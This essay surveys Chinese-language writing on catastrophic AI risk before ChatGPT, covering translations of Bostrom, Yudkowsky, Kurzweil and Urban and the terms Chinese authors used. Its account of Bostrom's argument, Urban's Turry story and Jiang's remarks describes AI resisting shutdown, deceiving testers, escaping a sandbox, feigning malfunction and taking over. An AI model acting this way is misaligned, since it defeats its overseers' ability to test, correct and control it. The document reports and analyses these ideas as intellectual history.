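# Chinese-language writing on catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT

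## The ideas, the Chinese terms and the period

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The best-known case for taking it seriously comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) later appeared in Chinese. Chinese computer scientists, engineers, philosophers, historians of science and journalists were arguing about the subject well before the chatbot ChatGPT brought it to wide public attention. Most of them wrote in Chinese for Chinese readers.

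The period runs from roughly 2005, when the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Chinese edition of Kurzweil's book opens with the prediction that computers will overtake human intelligence in 2045, according to a special issue on robots in Science & Technology Review (2015). The start and end dates are approximate. Most of the Chinese texts date from 2014 or later. One important source, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), came out after the period but reports answers collected from 1,032 people between May and July 2021. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and Sun Kang works at a research centre that Zeng founded.

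### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom had been writing about machines more intelligent than people since *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). His argument, put together from his papers and the book, has five steps.

1. A machine may come to exceed human ability. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* Bostrom cited several authors who saw a substantial chance of superintelligence within a few decades, perhaps through faster hardware and algorithms closer to those of the brain. He granted that it might take much longer. The argument needs only a chance that is not negligible.

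2. That machine may then improve itself quickly. Designing AI is intellectual work too, so a machine that does it better than people can produce a better version of itself, which can do the same again. In a piece for Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, Bostrom described this "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) as a matter of weeks or even hours. He thought that a gradual transition would be momentous as well.

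3. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the orthogonality thesis, because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can apply that skill to human welfare or to counting the grains of sand on an island.

4. Most goals give reasons to resist interference. Take a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, if pi is still its goal, and if it has more computers. It therefore has a reason to prevent a shutdown, to block changes to its goal and to gather resources, though nobody gave it a wish to live. Bostrom's name for this is the instrumental convergence thesis: very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

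5. Good behaviour under test therefore proves little. While its makers can still switch it off or rewrite it, a machine with a goal they would reject does best by cooperating. A machine with an acceptable goal cooperates too, so the test results look the same. Bostrom's term for what may follow is the "treacherous turn" (背叛转折): the AI cooperates while weak and stops once it is strong enough to prevail.

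In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, Bostrom illustrates the last step with a team that tests an AI in a sandbox, a closed environment. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the team lets it out. The AI need not have planned the turn long in advance. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy, which at first it can do only by giving useful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would meet the goal more fully, and it may conceal the idea until nobody can stop it. The turn also doesn't depend on the machine's survival. An AI that expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal could let them shut it down, or even malfunction in a reassuring way so that they trust the next system more.

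The two theses of 2012 do not predict a catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom allows exceptions, since a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis gives no probability that a real project would end up with a harmful goal, although he suspects that a simple goal such as calculating pi is easier to build in than a human-like set of values. An agent's reasons for guarding its goals have exceptions too, since it might change them to become a partner whom others can trust. The argument does remove two common grounds for confidence, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be benevolent and that a well-tested one is safe.

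None of the five steps requires the machine to be conscious. A machine can search for the best plan, and find that a shutdown would disrupt it, without feeling anything. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this reason, because it suggests an inner urge. He remarks that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them because not filing would interfere with other things they want. Many Chinese authors nevertheless treated the danger as depending on whether a machine was conscious.

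### What the Chinese terms cover

| Chinese | Pinyin | English | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 弱人工智能 | *ruo rengong zhineng* | weak (narrow) AI | AI for particular tasks |
| 强人工智能 | *qiang rengong zhineng* | strong AI | AI with general ability at or above the human level; many authors add consciousness |
| 通用人工智能 | *tongyong rengong zhineng* | artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks humans do |
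| 超级智能, 超人工智能 | *chaoji zhineng*, *chao rengong zhineng* | superintelligence, super AI | AI that exceeds humans in all, or nearly all, kinds of intellectual work |
| 生存风险 | *shengcun fengxian* | existential risk | a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects; often, more loosely, any threat to human survival |
| 安全 | *anquan* | safety, security | freedom from accidental harm, protection from attack, or both |

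Strong AI is the most troublesome term. English-speaking philosophers know it from John Searle, who used it for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. In Chinese it usually names a level of ability, but authors set the level differently. Zeng and Sun told their respondents that AGI can complete every task a human can, that superintelligence surpasses humans in every respect, and that strong AI means the two together. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, treated it as the stage between weak and super AI when he spoke to Science & Technology Review. He said that getting from weak to strong AI might take decades, while forecasts for getting from strong to super AI ranged from two years to thirty. He also said that loss of control would begin at the strong stage and be complete at the super stage. William Wang of Carnegie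 Mellon University places strong AI at the point where machines overtake people, which is how Wang (2015), in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), defines the technological singularity.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University (2021) used strong AI and AGI as equivalents in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*. They distinguished strong from weak AI by architecture, since a single strong system handles many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas weak AI needs a new system for each. They added that the concept of strong AI emphasises the existence of consciousness. An author who opposed building strong AI might therefore have meant a machine equal to people, one superior to them, or one with an inner life.

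It is hard to say how familiar the terms were. After the Go program AlphaGo beat a leading professional in March 2016, the science magazine Science & Technology Review already ran an interview headlined *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* ("The era of 'weak AI plus' has arrived", 2016). But Zeng and Sun recalled that strong AI and AGI were much less widely recognised in mid-2021 than in 2023.

The vocabulary of risk was even less settled. *Shengcun fengxian* literally means "survival risk", which doesn't convey Bostrom's further case, in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects. Liu Yidong, a historian at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote of "major science and technology risks" (科技重大风险) and "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识) in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (2020), which covers advanced technology in general. His colleague Wang Yanyu applied the same vocabulary to AI in *人工智能风险研究* (2020) and named "strong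 AI risk" as the major risk of the future. There was still no agreement on terms when Yang's *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025) distinguished an "existential problem" in philosophy, an "ontological risk" in the social sciences and a "catastrophic risk" in the sciences. A search for "existential risk" alone will therefore miss a good part of the Chinese literature.

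*Anquan* creates a different difficulty, because it can mean either "safety" or "security". The paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues has the official English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. An English reader would expect "safety" there, since much of the paper concerns models that nobody can interpret and machines that people can no longer control. "Security" also fits, because the paper discusses hackers, malicious software and data leaks, and it appeared in a group of articles on AI *anquan* and technological self-reliance. Because of the same ambiguity, a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may be only about stolen data.

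### The earlier dispute over thinking machines

Long before this, Chinese academics had argued about a different question, whether machines can think. One example is Xiong (1975), *围绕“机器能否思维”的思想斗争* ("The ideological struggle over whether machines can think"). Xiong Maosheng, of the philosophy department at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, oversaw the writing of the text as reference material, and its last line says it was completed on 16 November 1963. The university's journal printed it in 1975, after Xiong's death. The editors explained that it was still useful against the theory that computers "devalue" the human brain, and they named the Soviet leadership as a chief promoter of that theory.

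Xiong knew the Western discussion and quoted Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, on machines that acquire properties of living things once they are complex enough. He also quoted an unnamed British mathematician, evidently Alan Turing, on the prospect of thinking machines by the end of the century. Xiong replied that a computer extends the brain as a telescope extends the eye, and does nothing without a person. He also rejected the idea that thought is only the processing of information. In his Marxist account, matter moves in mechanical, physical, chemical, biological and social forms, and the higher forms cannot be reduced to the lower. A computer that performs operations no program had directly laid down was an awkward case for him. He answered that quantity can turn into quality, but only under the right conditions, which a lifeless machine lacks.

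Xiong did describe a robot takeover, summarising a Western book, *The Age of Robots*, in which robots replace people in one branch of work after another, gain experience, recognise their own "independence", seize the sources of energy, and finally enslave or exterminate humanity. He asked why people in capitalist countries believed such things, not whether they could happen, and answered in terms of class. In his account, owners dreamed of machines because machines never strike, while scientists sensed that their society was doomed and mistook its end for the end of mankind. He cited Wiener's fears about automated weapons and mass unemployment as an example of this despair, and concluded that it was capitalism that would perish. Throughout, he worried that talk of thinking machines would corrupt doctrine by blurring the line between human subject and man-made object and by belittling the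 masses, and he treated fear of the machines themselves only as a symptom of bourgeois panic.

In 1987 *Science & Technology Review* printed a translated article that discussed the same question without the politics. In *机器真的能思维吗* ("Can machines really think?"), Peter Denning, a computer scientist at NASA, compared three books. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus held that human experts do not work by rules and that conventional computers could not match them. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores wanted designers to stop trying to imitate people and build useful tools. James Albus proposed starting from the control systems of insects and birds and working up to the human brain. Denning left open whether some new kind of machine might think. The article mentions neither class struggle nor any threat to humanity, though one translated article cannot represent the whole decade.

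The Marxist approach continued in Yuan Wei's *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial intelligence: to rule humans or to serve them?"), published in a philosophy-of-science journal in 2021. Yuan argued from historical materialism that AI's benefits and risks both come from its use, which depends on a society's mode of production. Unlike Xiong, Yuan accepted that the risks were real.

### Where the later writing appeared

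The China Computer Federation's monthly magazine reached academic computer scientists, industrial engineers and their students, the people who might build advanced AI. It published William Wang's article on the singularity in June 2015. In early 2018, the computer scientists Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun published short opposing notes on strong AI in consecutive issues.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, *Strategic Study of CAE*, was closer to government, since the Academy advises the state on technology. It published the Peking University paper, and an Academy consulting project funded the work. Its readers therefore probably included officials and senior engineers. Philosophers and historians mostly wrote for one another, in philosophy journals or in journals such as the *Journal of Engineering Studies*, which published both Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu in its August 2020 issue.

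Newspapers had a much wider readership, and they tended to cover the subject through the remarks of famous foreigners. Science and Technology Daily's *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* (2014) began with the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark on American television that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. Wenhui Bao (2017), a Shanghai daily, printed an engineer's question about a Beijing lecture by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, together with a scholar's sceptical reply. Harari had predicted in the lecture that inorganic beings would replace organic ones.

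WeChat, the messaging and social media app, reached people who read none of these. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long post on superintelligence. According to Wang, a Chinese translation was circulating widely on WeChat by February, retitled as the strongest proof yet that AI was reaching the singularity. Wang published a rebuttal in the computing society's magazine four months later.

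## How translated books and articles brought the warnings to China

When Urban's post began to circulate, Kurzweil's book was already on sale in Chinese and newspapers had reported Hawking's fears. Books by Harari and Tegmark came later. The writers' views differed. Kurzweil looked forward to a merger of people and machines, whereas Bostrom feared a loss of control. How Chinese readers understood these works depended a good deal on translators, headline writers and booksellers.

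### A chapter on friendly AI

One of the fullest statements of the danger in Chinese is a translation of a chapter that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky is an American writer who helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's website hosts the translation, Yudkowsky (2006), *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* ("Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk"). The 2006 date is that of the English draft. The translation itself is undated and names no translator, so it may have appeared well after 2006, and nothing in it shows how many people read it.

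Yudkowsky begins with how easily people think they understand AI. They picture a human mind, although two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He calls one common mistake the "giant cheesecake fallacy". Someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake a city-sized cheesecake, the future will be full of cheesecake, without asking whether the machine would have that goal. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in claims that a powerful AI will exterminate humanity, or cure diseases, because it could. Its makers have to choose its goals, and he calls the task of choosing them well "Friendly AI" (友好人工智能).

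Attempts to build AI can fail in two ways. One is technical failure, in which the program does something other than what its makers expected. Yudkowsky tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about American army researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photographs of woods with camouflaged tanks and 50 of woods without. It sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

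Yudkowsky applies the story to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to tell from faces, voices and gestures when people are happy, and then to have this knowledge built in as their basic emotion. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a far more powerful one could get them by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Bostrom's later example of the electrodes in the sponsor's brain has the same structure, except that Yudkowsky's machine never has to conceal anything. It behaves well during development and disastrously afterwards because its situation has changed.

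In a philosophical failure, the makers succeed in building the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's example is communism. The first communists, he writes, were well-meaning people who expected their system to make others happier, and they were wrong. A programmer who built an AI to bring about communism, liberalism or anarchism would be giving it a means as its fixed goal instead of an end, and the AI could not reconsider if evidence showed that the system worked badly. The argument applies to any political creed, but the example probably didn't make the chapter easier to reprint in mainland China.

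Yudkowsky explains how quickly AI might improve by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The team had added uranium and graphite layer by layer, with no sudden change in method. Once each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that can improve its own ability to improve itself might have a similar threshold, so steady research could lead to a sudden leap. He admits he can't calculate whether this will happen, but recommends planning for it because a design that stays safe through a fast rise should also stay safe through a slow one.

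He had little hope of controlling the technology by law. Unlike uranium, computers are everywhere, and a rule that only works if every researcher in the world obeys it fails when one does not. He preferred what he called a local strategy, in which a small, well-funded group solves the problem before anyone builds a powerful AI without solving it. He also thought the neural networks of the day were a poor foundation, since nobody could see how they reached their decisions. Chinese readers who found this chapter had nearly all the arguments Bostrom would later make in his book, along with some views on strategy that Bostrom's readers might dispute.

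The translation is readable but gets an important definition wrong. In the Chinese, an existential catastrophe has to destroy all intelligent life on Earth, or all possibility of producing any, which leaves out the case in which people survive with a ruined future. That case is lost again later, where Yudkowsky uses Bostrom's nicknames for different kinds of existential disaster. "Bang", for sudden extinction, becomes an "explosive mutation" (爆炸变异). "Shriek", "whimper" and "crunch", which cover futures where something survives but most of the value is lost, are only transcribed by sound ("shriek" becomes 史瑞克, the Chinese name of the cartoon ogre Shrek), so readers can't recover Bostrom's distinction.

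### Kurzweil in print and Hawking on television

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in Chinese as *奇点临近*. According to Yin Chuanhong's 2015 review, *预言一种“深刻的变化”* ("Foretelling a 'profound change'"), China Machine Press published the first edition in March 2013, in a translation by Li Qingcheng, Dong Zhenhua and Tian Yuan. Yin, who was an editor at Science and Technology Daily, introduces Kurzweil as a prodigy and inventor, which would lead readers to take his forecasts as an engineer's. In Yin's account, Kurzweil decided at five to become an inventor, first encountered a computer at twelve, studied computer science and literature at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but was hardly ever seen in class, and went on to invent a flatbed scanner, a reading machine and a music synthesiser.

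Kurzweil meant his predictions as good news. He expected people to merge with machines by 2045 and escape death. The publisher put only the claim that computers would overtake people on the cover page, and without the rest it could serve as a warning. The journalist Liu Liyuan used it that way in an article of April 2015, which supplied the robot issue of Science & Technology Review with its passage on Kurzweil. The article's original headline in Wenhui Bao was "Is artificial intelligence humanity's 'Terminator'?" Liu took from the book the "law of accelerating returns", according to which more advanced societies advance faster. By Kurzweil's figures, progress in 2000 ran at five times the average rate of the twentieth century, and the twenty-first century would see a thousand times the progress of the twentieth.

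Hawking gave his warning in June 2014 on *Last Week Tonight*, an American comedy programme. When the presenter, John Oliver, asked why people should not be excited about fighting robots, Hawking replied that they would lose. Science and Technology Daily printed the exchange eight days later without mentioning that the programme was a comedy, and asked two Chinese roboticists for their opinion.

Wu Xinyu, of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, thought Hawking was wrong, at least in the short term. He said that robots lacked sudden inspiration, and that people could hardly build creativity into a machine before they understood how their own brains produced it. But Zhao Shuying, who directed an institute for AI and robotics at Northeastern University in Shenyang, said she would have given Oliver the same answer as Hawking. She was willing to say what robots could do, but did not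 dare to say that anything would always be beyond them. Neither discussed what a capable machine might be trying to achieve, and Hawking's joke had given them no reason to.

### Urban's post on WeChat

Tim Urban published a two-part essay on AI on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. The first part distinguishes narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Urban explains why getting from narrow AI to AGI is difficult, and why an intelligence explosion might make the step from AGI to superintelligence quick. He takes from Kurzweil the idea that people underestimate future progress because they project the past forward in a straight line.

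Urban relies on Bostrom to explain the danger and quotes him at the start of the second part. He pictures every species as walking along a beam from which it eventually falls into extinction. Superintelligence might push humanity off, or might let it fall on the other side, into immortality. He cites a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. He also tells a made-up story about Turry, a small company's robot whose task is to write ever better handwritten notes to customers. Turry cooperates, asks for an hour's access to the internet, and some weeks later kills everyone on Earth. It does so without hostility, because people might switch it off and their atoms are useful for making notes. The story takes a few minutes to read and illustrates the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn.

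According to Wang, the Chinese version that spread on WeChat in February was titled *人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲*, roughly "AI reaches the singularity: the strongest argument, a trilogy". Urban's original had two parts, and its title referred only to a road to superintelligence. The Chinese title described AI as already getting there, and it used Kurzweil's word "singularity" instead of Bostrom's "superintelligence". Wang says the essay concludes by comparing the first superintelligence to an almighty god descending on Earth, with the only remaining question being whether the god will be kind. In the English version, this comes at the end of the first part, and the second part tries to answer the question.

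The essay's WeChat title may have shaped the whole argument that followed. Wang's rebuttal is almost entirely about Kurzweil, his inventions and his vitamin pills, and never mentions Bostrom. A critic who had read the essay under a different title might have had to address Turry.

Wang doesn't say how many people read the Chinese version, but he reports that the essay astonished ordinary readers and that many were asking whether AI had really reached the point where people could only wait to die. The essay may also be the source of Jiang Xiaoyuan's range of two to thirty years for the step from strong to super AI, which comes from Liu Liyuan's article two months later. Urban had used the same three levels and the same two numbers. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75 per cent chance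 within thirty. Jiang named no source and could have found the survey elsewhere. If Urban was the source, two probabilities had become a range of predictions, and the remaining chance of a slower transition had been left out.

Liu also quotes James Barrat, the American who wrote *Our Final Invention*, on robots that learn enough to stop depending on people and then join together to rule them. Liu calls Barrat an AI expert, though he was a documentary film-maker. Liu sorts worries about AI into three levels. The first is that people may misuse the technology or build it badly, the second is that they may come to depend on it until their lives lose meaning, and the third is that AI may turn bad and harm them because it is conscious. Bostrom's case doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels, because his machine is not misused or conscious and works exactly as built.

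Jiang said that if AIs ever did rebel, they would surely agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test (in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human), so that people wouldn't become wary. This is close to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", and Jiang presented it as his own idea.

### Hawking's speech to Beijing in 2017

At the end of April 2017 Hawking addressed a Chinese audience directly, in a video speech recorded for the Beijing meeting of the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC), a technology industry event. The organisers published the text on their WeChat account, and The Intellectual (2017), an online science magazine founded by three Chinese scholars, reprinted it in English and Chinese side by side.

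Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He saw no real difference between what a brain and a computer could achieve, so he concluded that computers could in theory surpass people. His short-term concerns included self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs, and in the long term he worried that people could lose control of a superintelligence that did not act as they wished. He said that existing tools such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) and simple utility functions (numerical scores of how desirable an outcome is) were not enough to solve that problem, and that more research was needed. He also described the January 2015 open letter he had signed with Elon Musk and many AI researchers, its twelve-page list of research priorities, and a proposal in a report to the European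 Parliament that every robot have a kill switch.

A few small changes in the Chinese text make Hawking sound more frightened than he does in the recorded speech. He suggested that "we should all stop for a moment" and direct research towards social benefit, but in the Chinese, scientific research itself should pause for a moment. Where he said that AI might "conceivably" destroy humanity, the Chinese has "very likely" (很可能). He also said that AI would "take off on its own", meaning that it would accelerate, which was translated as breaking free of its restraints (脱离束缚).

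Other changes in the translation weakened Hawking's warning. He had said that the development of "full AI", meaning AI that matches people in everything, could end the human race. In the Chinese, the danger comes from the "all-round development" of AI, with no mention of AI reaching human level. The open letter was about "robust and beneficial" AI, where "robust" means that a system keeps working properly under unexpected conditions. The translator rendered "robust" as *qiangda* (强大), "powerful", and turned the title into a recommendation to give priority to research on powerful and beneficial AI. Another error began in the English transcript, which has the meaningless phrase "days topic outcomes" where Hawking must have said "dystopic outcomes". The translator tried to make sense of the phrase, and the Chinese became a question about whether such a topic could become reality nowadays.

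Eight questions from China followed the speech. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, said that Hawking often spoke of restraining AI but that people were harder to restrain. He asked how to restrain the big internet companies, which could profit from their users' data. Hawking proposed banning the use of personal information and suggested quantum encryption, which he expected the security services to oppose. Fu Sheng, the head of the software company Cheetah Mobile, asked whether the soul might be a quantum phenomenon. Hawking replied that computers' recent victories at chess and Go showed that there was no essential difference between brain and computer, and that he considered the afterlife a fairy story.

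A user of the social network Weibo asked Hawking what would drive the next revolution. He named computer science, including AI, and added that people must make sure they controlled AI and not the reverse. Zhang Ya-Qin, then president of the search company Baidu, asked what would come after data-driven computation and AI as a way of understanding the universe, and Hawking talked about quantum gravity in reply. The physicist Zhang Shoucheng of Stanford asked what to write on the back of an envelope to tell aliens about human achievement, and Hawking chose Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's last theorem. The host asked him to recommend three books, and another Weibo user asked for advice on life.

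The last question came from Hu Haiquan, a musician and investor, who asked about man-made disasters that could cause extinction. Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water. He did not mention AI, and nobody asked him how to control a superintelligence or whether he was right that one might come. The questioners had probably submitted their questions before they heard the speech, so the questions are poor evidence of how they received it. They do show what a group of prominent people in Chinese technology wanted to ask Hawking when they had one question each.

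### Harari and Tegmark

Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* has the Chinese title *未来简史*, "A brief history of the future", which makes the book sound like a survey. The Latin title means "man the god" and refers to his thesis about what people may become. Harari spoke in Beijing on 6 July 2017, and two days later Wenhui Bao held a public discussion on AI in Shanghai. Liu Dingyi, an engineer, brought up the lecture there and said Harari had told his audience they would live to see inorganic beings move to Mars.

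Yu Hai, the scholar who replied, thought that Harari had contradicted himself. Harari granted that machines so far had intelligence without consciousness, but Yu argued that inorganic beings could replace organic ones only if the replacements were conscious. Without consciousness, machines might predict what people like but would not understand why anyone loves *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Yu thought algorithms might master most people, whose habits are fairly mechanical, but never the few who invent the algorithms. Yu could not say whether those few would one day give machines a "heart", but trusted that future humans would not let their own creation destroy them.

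This objection works against a story about successors who carry on where humanity stopped, but not against Bostrom's argument, since a machine need not understand *Hamlet* to take control of the electricity supply. Harari's book had introduced Chinese readers to the conclusion that machines might replace people, but Bostrom's reasons for it were missing, at least from this exchange.

At the same event, Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, attributed to Hawking the forecast that machines would take over half of 750 human occupations within twenty years, and thought it was exaggerated. In the Beijing speech less than three months earlier, Hawking had said much more about loss of control than about lost jobs, which he covered in a few sentences.

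Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of 2015. His *Life 3.0* was available in Chinese as *生命3.0* by September 2019, when Gao Feiwen (2019) introduced it to readers of SpaChina, a magazine for the spa trade. Gao opens with a Russian media magnate who planned to move human minds into machines and live for ever, then asks how far people can develop in the age of intelligence and what it will mean for their health and lifespan. Gao says that Tegmark's institute made AI safety a worldwide movement, with over 100 million dollars and more than 8,000 leading AI experts in two years. Both numbers are doubtful, since Musk's gift, which Gao also mentions, was 10 million dollars, and the 8,000 were probably people who had signed the open letter.

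In Taiwan, the online bookseller Bokelai (博客來) advertised the English edition of *Life 3.0* with a Chinese description written by its staff. They first asked whether future robots will be conscious, then whether people can control machines smarter than themselves and whether those machines will destroy humanity. They also promised career advice for today's children and warned that some readers might find the book like science fiction. Tegmark discusses all of these subjects, but the order of the questions would not have shown customers his view that people should worry about a machine's competence, whether or not it is conscious.

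The Taiwanese computer bookshop Tenlong lists a traditional-character translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* under the title *超智慧：AI風險的最佳解答*, "Superintelligence: the best answer to AI risk". This is bolder than the English subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and than Bostrom's own description of the matter as "an extremely difficult problem with an unknown time to solve it", which Urban quoted at the head of his second part. The shop gives no year for the translation, which may well be later than ChatGPT. English-speaking academics had treated the book as a contribution to research from the start. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it in *Futures* under the keywords "existential risk" and "responsible innovation", three months after Yin reviewed Kurzweil in *Science & Technology Review*.

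### The words that translators chose

No common vocabulary came out of all this, because each translator started afresh.

| English | Chinese rendering | Literal sense | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| existential risk | 生存危机 | survival crisis | Yudkowsky |
| existential risk | 存在风险 | risk to existence, or "risks exist" | Hawking's speech in The Intellectual; Bokelai |
| intelligence explosion | 智力爆炸 | explosion of intellect | Yudkowsky |
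| intelligence explosion | 智能爆发 | outburst of intelligence | Hawking's speech in The Intellectual |
| superintelligence | 超人工智能 | super AI | Urban's essay, as Wang quotes it |
| superintelligence | 超级智能 | super-level intelligence | Hawking's speech in The Intellectual |
| superintelligence | 超智慧 | super-wisdom | Bostrom's title at Tenlong |

Some of these differences are harmless, but others could mislead readers. *Cunzai fengxian* (存在风险) is also the ordinary Chinese for "there are risks", so a reader who met the name of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Hawking's speech could easily have taken it for an institute that studies risks in general. *Zhili* (智力), in the Yudkowsky translation, also appears in the Chinese for "IQ test", so it encourages readers to compare Einstein with other people. Yudkowsky complains in that very chapter that people hear "intelligence" this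 way, when they should think of people compared with mice. *Zhihui* (智慧), in the Taiwanese title, can mean wisdom, which suggests good judgement about what to want, but according to the orthogonality thesis a superintelligence need not have such judgement.

*Beipan zhuanzhe* (背叛转折), a translation of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", literally means "betrayal turning point". The translation is fair, but *beipan*, which is used for betraying a ruler or a friend, implies an earlier loyalty. The AI Bostrom describes was never loyal and cooperated because doing so served its goal, which may never have changed. The English "treacherous" has some of this drawback too.

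Two more of Bostrom's terms, both for ways of giving a superintelligence acceptable motives, are hard to translate into Chinese. "Domesticity" means limiting the scope of its ambitions, for instance to answering questions with as little effect on the rest of the world as possible. The dictionary equivalents refer to housework and family life, or to the taming of animals, which is misleading because it suggests breaking a wild creature's will. "Augmentation" means starting with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent. The obvious Chinese word is *zengqiang* (增强), which the Yudkowsky translation uses for the enhancement of human intelligence. It conveys the increase in ability but not the existing motives, which are the reason for using the method.

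"Indirect normativity" is the most difficult term to translate, because a word-for-word Chinese version would convey only that a norm is indirect. The term means specifying a process by which an AI can work out what its makers would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of writing down the values they want. The idea is easiest to understand through Yudkowsky's criticism of the communist machine, whose makers had fixed their conclusion and left it no means of finding their mistake.

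### Which works people used

Books by Kurzweil, Bostrom and Tegmark were all on sale in the Chinese-speaking world, as shown by shop catalogues listing their prices and translators. The bookshop Tenlong had one copy of Bostrom's English paperback in stock, and customers who bought that edition had also bought handbooks on web design and the programming language Scala. Some of them were probably programmers, but sales records don't show whether they finished the book.

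There is less evidence that anybody used these works, and most of it concerns the popular ones. Liu Liyuan argued from Kurzweil's law, Wang gave Urban four pages in a professional magazine, and the engineer in Shanghai raised Harari's prediction at a public meeting. People drew on films and television at least as much. In Liu's article, Jiang explained the rise from strong to super AI with *Lucy*, a thriller in which a woman gains the full use of her brain, and the danger of networked machines with *Eagle Eye* and the television series *Person of Interest*. In Shanghai, an audience member asked a question about immortality based on the series *Black Mirror*. The best evidence of serious use of Bostrom and Tegmark comes from engineers, since the 2021 Peking University paper drew on both.

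The newspapers and magazines passed on almost no technical work on how to control an advanced AI. The most specific statement of the problem they printed was Hawking's sentence about reinforcement learning and utility functions, and none of the eight questioners asked about it. In 2006 there had been almost nothing technical to translate, and Yudkowsky apologised for having no mainstream research to cite. A research agenda existed by the time of Hawking's speech, but the only reference to it at the conference was a mention of twelve pages attached to a letter. Chinese computer scientists did not depend on translation as the general public did. Every item in Wang's list of references is in English, so he and his colleagues could have read in English the work they did not discuss.

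## Computer scientists who called the danger unscientific or remote

Wang was one of several Chinese computer scientists, some working in America, who thought outsiders were frightening the public about machines they did not understand. They usually argued that the forecasts had no scientific method behind them, that the techniques of the day could not produce strong AI, and that alarm was damaging research. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader could accept all three and still think the danger worth preparing for.

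### Wang on Kurzweil and the singularity

Wang was a doctoral student working on machine learning, language and speech when he published his essay in June 2015. He began by asking whether "singularity theory" was a scientific theory. He traced the idea to Vernor Vinge, an American science-fiction writer who predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would then end. Kurzweil had turned this into a theory with a date. Wang took his standard from a booklet on creationism by the US National Academy of Sciences, which defines a scientific theory as a well-supported explanation of some part of the natural world that brings together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses.

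Wang wrote that singularity theory had no precise mathematical statement, no proof, no proposed technique, no measure for checking it, and no repeatable experiments behind it. According to Wang, mainstream AI researchers had never accepted the theory, and it had contributed nothing to the technology in the ten years since Kurzweil's book.

This is a fair criticism of the date 2045, since there is no agreed unit for measuring the progress that Kurzweil's law is supposed to describe. But Wang's standard suits explanations of things that already exist. Nobody can run a repeatable experiment on a machine that hasn't been built, so the standard also rules out any confident forecast that such a machine will be harmless. Bostrom's argument about goals doesn't depend on a date, and a critic could have examined it step by step.

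Wang then asked who Kurzweil was and why he promoted the theory. He searched the papers of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and found none by Kurzweil. In DBLP, a large index of computer science publications, he found only a few items from the previous twenty years, which he dismissed as abstracts without technical content or articles without data. He also disputed Kurzweil's claim to have invented speech synthesis and speech recognition, crediting Bell Labs, IBM and researchers including several at his own university, Carnegie Mellon. He left readers to check the claims about the scanner and the reading machine.

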